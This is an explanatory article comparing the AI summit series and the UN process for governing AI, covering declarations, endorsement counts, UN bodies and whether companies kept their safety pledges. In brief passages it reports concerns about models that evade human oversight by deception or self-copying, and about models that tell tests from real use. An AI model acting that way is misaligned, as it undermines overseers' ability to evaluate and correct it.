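# AI safety summits and the United Nations: the dispute over who should govern AI internationally

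## The two tracks: the summits and the UN process

Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence at a series of summits and in the United Nations General Assembly. The summits have been held at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The host government runs each summit and decides whom to invite, while all 193 UN member states have a seat in the General Assembly.

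The dispute is over whether the summits or the UN process should shape international rules for AI. Many governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which often disagree with one another) hold that all countries should help make rules that apply to all. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed the underlying complaint about AI in a speech that the United Nations published: "Today, that power sits in the hands of a few." Defenders of the summits answer that a small group can act sooner and more precisely if it includes the states and companies that build the most advanced systems. The United States helped lead both tracks at first but now rejects global governance of AI in either.

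Neither track has produced binding law. A state that endorses a summit statement takes on no legal duty. The General Assembly can set up bodies within the UN, but its resolutions on AI do not require any state to regulate the technology.

### The four summits

The British government hosted the first summit, on frontier AI, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the hosts said they wanted a small group of governments, companies, researchers and civil society bodies that had already thought about the subject. They capped the meeting at around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. They also set the agenda in advance. Its two main items were misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.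 The hosts left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes that were already dealing with them.

The UK government's published guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the British, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and seven multilateral organisations, one of which is the UN. It also includes about 40 names from industry, so companies outnumbered governments.

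Twenty-eight states and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The endorsers included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Chile endorsed it without appearing among the confirmed guests, while New Zealand, a confirmed guest, added its name only in October 2024. The governments wrote of a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed that the developers of such models bear a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, which could differ from country to country. They resolved to bring in more countries and to meet again in 2024. A British minister's report to the UK Parliament also lists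 among the summit's results a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The summit had two tiers, and the leaders' session produced the Seoul Declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists all the participants in the declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. These are the Group of Seven rich democracies, three other states and the EU. China and India are not on the list, nor is any country in Africa or Latin America. The leaders backed a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that research and test advanced models. They also took some care not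 to present themselves as a rival to the UN. In paragraph 8 of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they welcomed the General Assembly's first AI resolution and the talks then under way in New York on digital cooperation.

The ministers met the next day in a larger group. According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the session brought together 30 countries, the EU and the UN, all participants in the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-seven states and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement, which is more technical than the leaders' statement. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies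 and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. The endorsers included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico. China did not endorse the statement, but Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

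Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that their core pledge was not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

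The summit series reached Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France co-chaired the meeting with India and called it the AI Action Summit; "safety" was no longer in the name. The final statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, records participants from more than 100 countries and endorsements from 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The endorsing states include China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa.

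The priorities in Paris differed greatly from Bletchley's. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, protect jobs and limit AI's energy use. Nine states, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. On frontier safety, the signatories mostly praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They also reaffirmed their commitment to two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and asked that the various efforts not duplicate one another.

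The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the summit's statement. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes their refusals to very different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", while the Americans objected more fundamentally to the whole drift towards regulation. Oddly for the series, China endorsed the statement, but Britain, which had hosted the first summit, and the United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, did not.

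India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, reversed that. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The declaration came out late, on Saturday 21 February, and published counts of its endorsers differ because states kept joining afterwards. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it by 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), also gives 91. The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), predates the addition of Costa Rica and Guatemala. It names 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the final tally is 89 states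 and two organisations. The embassy's list includes the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

The governments could all agree partly because the text commits them to so little. It has seven themes, which the hosts called *chakras*, including skills, access to computing resources, AI in science and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the governments "take note of" a voluntary charter, platform or playbook. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "safety" or "frontier". Its closest reference to these subjects is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" that commends industry-led voluntary measures. Companies also made separate promises in New Delhi. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, one was to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it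 affects jobs and productivity.

### How exclusive were they?

Critics often call the summits exclusive, objecting to who could attend, who could sign or who set the agenda. The counts are relevant to each complaint in a different way.

| Summit | States taking part | States endorsing | African states among them | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | about 28 | 28, later 29 (plus EU) | 3 | UK |
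| Seoul, leaders | 10 | 10 (plus EU) | 0 | South Korea and UK |
| Seoul, ministers | 30 | 27 (plus EU) | 3 | South Korea and UK |
| Paris, 2025 | over 100 | 58 (plus EU and African Union Commission) | 7 | France and India |
| New Delhi, 2026 | about 118 | 89 (plus EU and one UN agency) | 12 | India |

The charge that the summits were exclusive fits the attendance at Bletchley and Seoul well. The British government deliberately and openly chose a short guest list, and its press release called the guests "leading AI nations" (UK government, 2023). China attended both summits, however, so neither was limited to Western countries. The charge is hard to sustain for Paris and New Delhi, since more than half of the world's states attended each.

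The summit declarations stayed open to new signatories, except for the Seoul leaders' declaration, which was limited to eleven invited participants. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year after the summit, and three states joined the New Delhi declaration within days. A missing signature also doesn't prove that a country was excluded, since the United States and Britain both attended the Paris summit and chose not to sign.

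Still, 89 states is fewer than half of the UN's membership. Pakistan, Vietnam, Argentina and the Democratic Republic of the Congo appear on none of the four summits' lists. Nigeria and South Africa endorsed the Paris statement but are not on the New Delhi list.

The complaint is strongest when applied to the agenda, and inviting more participants did not resolve it. At every summit the host and its co-chair framed the discussion. For Bletchley, Britain picked the two main risks and then gathered wider views through four official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and techUK, all British bodies. France and India consulted more broadly. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the two countries' working group on governance, describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international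 organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Still, 29 states is about as many as attended Bletchley. A government that disliked New Delhi's seven themes could decline to sign, or it could offer to host a later summit, as Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have done.

As the summits grew, discussion of catastrophic risk faded, from a central place at Bletchley to nothing in New Delhi. The longer guest list may have caused this, but the hosts and the US administration also changed, and four summits are too few to separate these causes.

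### The UN process

The UN track began with two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, each led by one of the two largest AI powers. The United States led resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on international cooperation to build AI capacity, meaning the skills, computing power and infrastructure that poorer countries lack. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, but neither created an institution.

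On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A few days earlier, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, had published its own proposals for UN work on AI. The member states took most of another year to settle the details of the panel and the dialogue.

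Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The hardest question was whether the Dialogue should end in a text that governments negotiate. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces this question through the drafts. The June 2025 version provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. In July, this became a negotiated "declaration". Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Compact.

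The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's record lists it as "adopted without vote", which means only that no state insisted on one. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but did not. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc in which 134 developing countries negotiate at the UN, supported the AI resolution. But it warned other states not to mistake the Group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks for a retreat from its priorities, above all capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes.

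The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the two bodies modest powers. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

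The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs if it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may write that the evidence for some danger is strong, or that a given safeguard tends to fail, but they may not tell governments which policy to adopt. They have no authority to test a company's models or demand its data. The co-chairs go before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear what governments think of their work.

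The Global Dialogue is a meeting open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", including companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside other UN events. The Panel presents its report there. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe, secure and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and open-source models. Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, choose the main topics and write a summary at the end. The clearest formal difference from the summits is that no single host government controls the agenda. However, the participants cannot adopt binding rules.

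Neither body's mandate covers military AI. The summits have also excluded it, according to a footnote in the Paris statement, so a state worried about AI in weapons has to raise the issue elsewhere.

Funding is also limited. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and the General Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example to pay for travel by delegates from developing countries. Neither body is guaranteed to be permanent, as the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

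## The case for governing AI through the United Nations

The case for governing AI through the UN starts with the fact that every government has a seat in the assembly that created the two UN bodies, though the bodies themselves are weak. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes the case most fully. The advisory body's 39 experts came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and one of its two co-chairs, James Manyika, is a Google executive. They called the text a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point.

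Their central argument is about fairness. AI will affect nearly everyone, they wrote, so if a few developers and their home countries govern it, most people will live with the results "without their having any say". The argument holds even if the few govern well. A hospital in Malawi might rely on a model trained in California, under safety rules that ministers agreed in London, and nobody in Malawi would have had a chance to object.

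A UN seat goes to a government, though, rather than to the people AI affects, such as hospital patients. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, make this case for civil society in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They welcome the move away from the "usual clique of Western nations" that has dominated such forums. The British government decided which civil society groups could attend the Bletchley summit, whereas the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue consulted for six months and received more than half of their written suggestions from Asia and Africa. But Aneja and Gupta add that power is also unequal within countries, and they want community groups to have a formal way to shape the Dialogue's priorities. They noticed that the first session hardly covered domestic surveillance and AI in war, two subjects on which many governments would have to answer for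 their own conduct.

The Advisory Body also expected small groups to neglect problems that were not their own. Its members listed subjects that matter in some regions but are rarely on the agendas of the major initiatives: access to computing power, AI skills, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's Scientific Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 UN members.

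There is decent evidence that the agenda depends on who sets it. Before the first Global Dialogue, the organisers asked participants to rank their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups chose safety. The summits' agendas also changed with the host. However, India got skills and computing power onto the agenda by hosting a summit, so a developing country doesn't strictly need the UN for that. And military AI, one of the neglected subjects on the list, is outside the mandates of both UN bodies.

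Supporters of UN governance also expect states to comply more readily with rules they helped to write. The Advisory Body wrote that any future "red lines" for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with "global buy-in" and monitoring. But its members acknowledged that an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more countries can run one, while the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive. If the most advanced systems are the main danger, agreement among the few states that can build them might be enough, at least for a while.

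The experts' own historical examples also fit the compliance argument badly. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, yet states far beyond the G7 follow its recommendations because ignoring them damages their reputation. Countries meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety standards partly because their aircraft could otherwise lose access to foreign markets. In both cases states comply to avoid these consequences, whether or not they helped to write the rules. The fairness argument is much harder to answer.

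### The count of 118 countries

The experts supported their claim of exclusion with a count. They chose seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, all of them spanning more than one region:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
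- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

They then counted how many of the seven each UN member state had joined.

| Initiatives joined | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The seven states at the top are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 at the bottom include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They include only one of the 23 Eastern European states and none of the 29 in the Western group.

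The count of 118 states depends heavily on the sample, which left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. Since the Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, including them would have cut the count to roughly zero. The experts disclosed the omission, and it is reasonable if the aim is to measure participation outside the UN. But they also wrote in their summary that whole parts of the world had been "left out of international AI governance conversations". The count doesn't support that claim, because the same 118 states had taken part in two such conversations at the General Assembly that year.

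Several of the seven initiatives come from groups with limited membership, such as the G7 and the OECD. Only the G7's seven members could have joined every initiative, so the top row of the table was more or less fixed in advance. Without the G7 statement, nine states would have joined all of the remaining six. Including these groups does not inflate the count of 118 states that joined none, because adding an initiative can only lower that count or leave it unchanged. The bigger problem is that most countries are outside the G7 or the OECD for reasons unrelated to AI, not because they were shut out of AI negotiations. The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention are open to non-members, though the experts doubted that this would widen representation quickly enough.

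A state also did not count as a participant just because the European Union or the African Union was one. This hardly changes the result for Europe, where nearly every state had joined something in its own name. It could matter more for Africa in any updated count, because the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement in 2025. Crediting its members with that endorsement would move almost the whole continent out of the bottom row, but it would not show that any of those governments had helped shape the text.

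The method's biggest weakness is that it mostly counts signatures. Kenya and Nigeria get credit for signing the Bletchley Declaration, although Britain had already set the agenda. The only clear exception is the Council of Europe's drafting group, whose members took part in the writing. Of the 75 states that had joined any initiative, 44 had joined just one or two. So the count may well overstate how many governments had real influence.

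The figure of 118 is also out of date. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by 89 states, while only 75 had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least a dozen of the 118 that had joined none must have endorsed it. But only 12 of the endorsers are African, so more than 40 African states have not endorsed the most inclusive summit text so far.

By mid-2024, most states in Africa, Asia and Latin America had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, while every state in the Western group had joined at least one. The count doesn't show why. The slide version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, adds that the 118 states that had joined none include nine of the top 60 AI nations. That may reassure someone who thinks the builders of AI should make the rules, since the other 109 rank lower. But it doesn't answer the fairness argument,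 which is about who AI affects.

### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of capacity-building centres, a global fund, a framework for training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Member states created the panel and the dialogue but scaled both down. The experts had wanted the panel to produce quarterly research digests and an annual report, and the dialogue to meet twice a year. The General Assembly approved one report and one meeting a year. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel attributed the AI divide to unequal power to influence how the technology develops, as well as to unequal access. The second Dialogue is due in New York in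 May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked for an office that would build on that of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The AI office thus became the broader Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles AI along with other digital matters. In September 2026, it held a day of meetings in New York, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*.

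The capacity network is at an early stage. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

The fund has moved more slowly. In the Compact, governments only asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building, without creating a fund. He did so in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The aim was to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* tracking page lists this step as "completed", which refers to the report and not to any money. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres then told the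 New Delhi summit he was aiming for $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon.

The standards exchange and the data framework fared worst in the Compact. Governments only called on the existing standards bodies to work together, and they encouraged countries to cooperate on representative, high-quality data sets. The Advisory Body wrote in its slides that the passages on data "need to be worked on".

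This record is awkward for the governments that care most about the UN track. Within a year of the Compact, member states agreed to hold talks and assess evidence, which cost little, but the UN still depends on volunteers for computing power and training, which are expensive.

### Why the experts did not propose an agency

Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body could have recommended the functions, form and timetable of a new international AI agency. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted one with "muscle and teeth", but the body decided against recommending an agency for the time being.

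The Advisory Body had political and legal reasons for not proposing an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It found little support among member states for an expensive new organisation, and it wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Governments had also not agreed to any treaty obligations on AI whose breach an agency could investigate. The Advisory Body concluded that nobody in the consultations had yet made the case for such an agency.

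The experts also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency was founded on the bargain that states could share in peaceful nuclear technology if they guaranteed not to turn it into weapons. This works because nuclear energy depends on a few specific materials, states hold much of the supply, and the weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has a vast range of uses, companies hold many of its strongest capabilities, and the experts expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Aviation and shipping are poor models too, because regulators can tell a civilian aircraft from a military one more easily than they can separate civilian from military uses of a general-purpose AI model.

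Still, they suggested that governments might reconsider if developers came close to building systems that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to a responsible party, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". They recognized that a response that begins only after a threat has appeared may come too late, so they wanted the Scientific Panel to watch for such signs. The Panel that governments created can report that a threshold is near, but it can't recommend an agency, because its mandate rules out policy advice.

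### The Group of 77 and China

At the UN, developing countries have jointly insisted on taking part in AI governance but have been vague about what the rules should be. When the General Assembly set the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, according to the United Nations. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the same text but put more weight on the Panel's scientific independence and on a role for groups outside government.

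Uruguay spoke for the bloc in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Uruguay's delegate asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion, and regretted that the United States had forced a vote. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The UN's summaries of these speeches include no proposal for what AI developers should have to do.

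China supports the UN track and is building its own organisation alongside it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve of them are Asian, ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports that by November it had 38 founding members and was still preparing for full operation. On 6 November, China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border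 corruption* (2026).

How the new organisation fits with a central role for the UN is open to dispute. Under the agreement, it is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). That does not make it a UN body, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. In the same speech he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The organisation has about a fifth of the UN's members. If the Advisory Body repeated its count today, it would find one more initiative from outside the UN that most states have not joined, although China is inviting others to join.

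### Divisions within the Global South

Critics of the UN case object that there is no single Global South for the summits to exclude. India, Kenya and Brazil all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and India later hosted a summit. All three were also partner countries at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies.

Some countries' alignments are more complicated. Costa Rica co-led the UN negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 both joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan also joined, and three weeks later it signed China's agreement in Shanghai. Pakistan, which is on none of the four summits' lists, signed in Shanghai too. When the Assembly voted on the Panel's members, Paraguay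 and the United States voted against them, and Tunisia abstained.

The objection succeeds against the claim that developing countries have an agreed alternative to the summits' approach to AI. As far as the record shows, they agree on little beyond taking part and getting help with skills and computing power. The objection is weaker against the fairness argument. Brazil can deal with the G7 in June and help found a Chinese-led organisation in July because it is large enough that both want it involved. Inviting Brazil or India gives no voice to a small state that no host thinks to invite, but at the UN that state has the same vote as Brazil or India.

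## The case for smaller groups, and the American case against global governance

A country with no AI industry has the same vote at the UN as the United States. Defenders of smaller groups think this is a poor way to deal with frontier AI, since only a few governments can do much about it. They want closer cooperation among fewer governments. People often confuse this position with the Trump administration's because both oppose the UN track, but the administration doesn't want an international body of any size to govern AI.

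### Why a small group might agree on more

The fullest argument for a small group came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out that no other forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems. They expect that a summit with the UN's full membership would lose focus and struggle to reach agreements. They also value the summits' regular schedule, which they say gave the companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul a deadline and an audience. They add that attention from heads of government strengthened the companies' safety teams. The paper's 30 contributors include researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Google DeepMind, and they don't all agree with every recommendation.

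Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reach a similar conclusion on geopolitical grounds. They note that up to the end of 2024, only a few countries and large technology companies had the money and data to build the general-purpose models that other AI products depend on. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national security, so they cooperate most deeply with their allies, and a broader group has less common ground. Kerry and colleagues would therefore start with a core group and work outwards. On military AI, for instance, they see no chance of a wide agreement until the United States and China agree with each other. They prefer many overlapping groups to a single club that runs everything, so that when one stalls another can carry on.

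Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, had already suggested that the UN should spread access to AI, build capacity, and use the more agile networks instead of placing itself above them. Many governments would welcome the help with access and capacity, since capacity-building is their own first priority, but it offers nothing to a government that wants a say over safety rules.

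The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the Scientific Panel. Taken strictly, the argument from concentration supports talks between those two governments alone, and by that standard the 28 states at Bletchley were already far more than necessary.

A narrow subject doesn't require a small group. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where a clear scope helped. That treaty was open to every state. Companies also take part in UN meetings. Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The summits' real advantage is that they got companies to put safety promises in writing.

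### The International AI Safety Report

The best evidence for the small-group case is probably the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley in November 2023. An interim version came out six months later and the first full edition in January 2025. The UN took longer, with its Scientific Panel presenting a preliminary report about 21 months after member states agreed to create the panel.

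More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. Twenty-nine states, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The states include China, India, Brazil and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but not the United States, which had backed the first edition. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

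Like the UN's Scientific Panel, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They try to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. One of their more worrying findings is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release.

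For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's Scientific Panel. The two projects are closely tied through Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, as Tanner and colleagues report.

So a smaller group did produce a serious assessment sooner, with China taking part. But its work depends heavily on the goodwill of one government, because Britain's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The governments that receive the evidence can also ignore it. Later in the month that the second edition came out, they endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word "risk".

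### The safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes that leaders had backed at Seoul launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. China did not join. Velasco and colleagues warned that China might feel shut out and lose interest if the summits relied heavily on the network.

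In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay.

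The network has kept working under its new name. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI. The guidance is for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, since a badly run test can make a model look weaker than it is.

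This work is useful, and ten members can do it more easily than 193. The guidance can help an evaluator measure a danger properly, but it is far from governance because it doesn't commit any government to act on the result.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule for the companies themselves. Four more companies have joined the original 16. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

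Many signatories missed the February 2025 deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not kept every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

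The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, covers nine leading companies. Seven had signed, and five of those had published. The other two, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published about 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed, which leaves a large gap in an agreement meant to cover the main developers.

The Seoul summit did not prompt all 12 frameworks, since the first company policy of this kind dates from September 2023, before even the Bletchley summit. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 policies, while the original version of August 2024 covered only three, so the deadline probably pushed some companies to write one.

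Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where firms have managed serious risks for decades. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

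| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Nuclear industry standards are a harsh test for a practice that was two years old, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The last column is harder to excuse, because it shows that a typical company could triple its score by copying what its competitors have already promised. The scoring also involves judgement and covers only what a company has written down, and a company may do more or less than its document requires.

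Vague wording is the bigger problem, because it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

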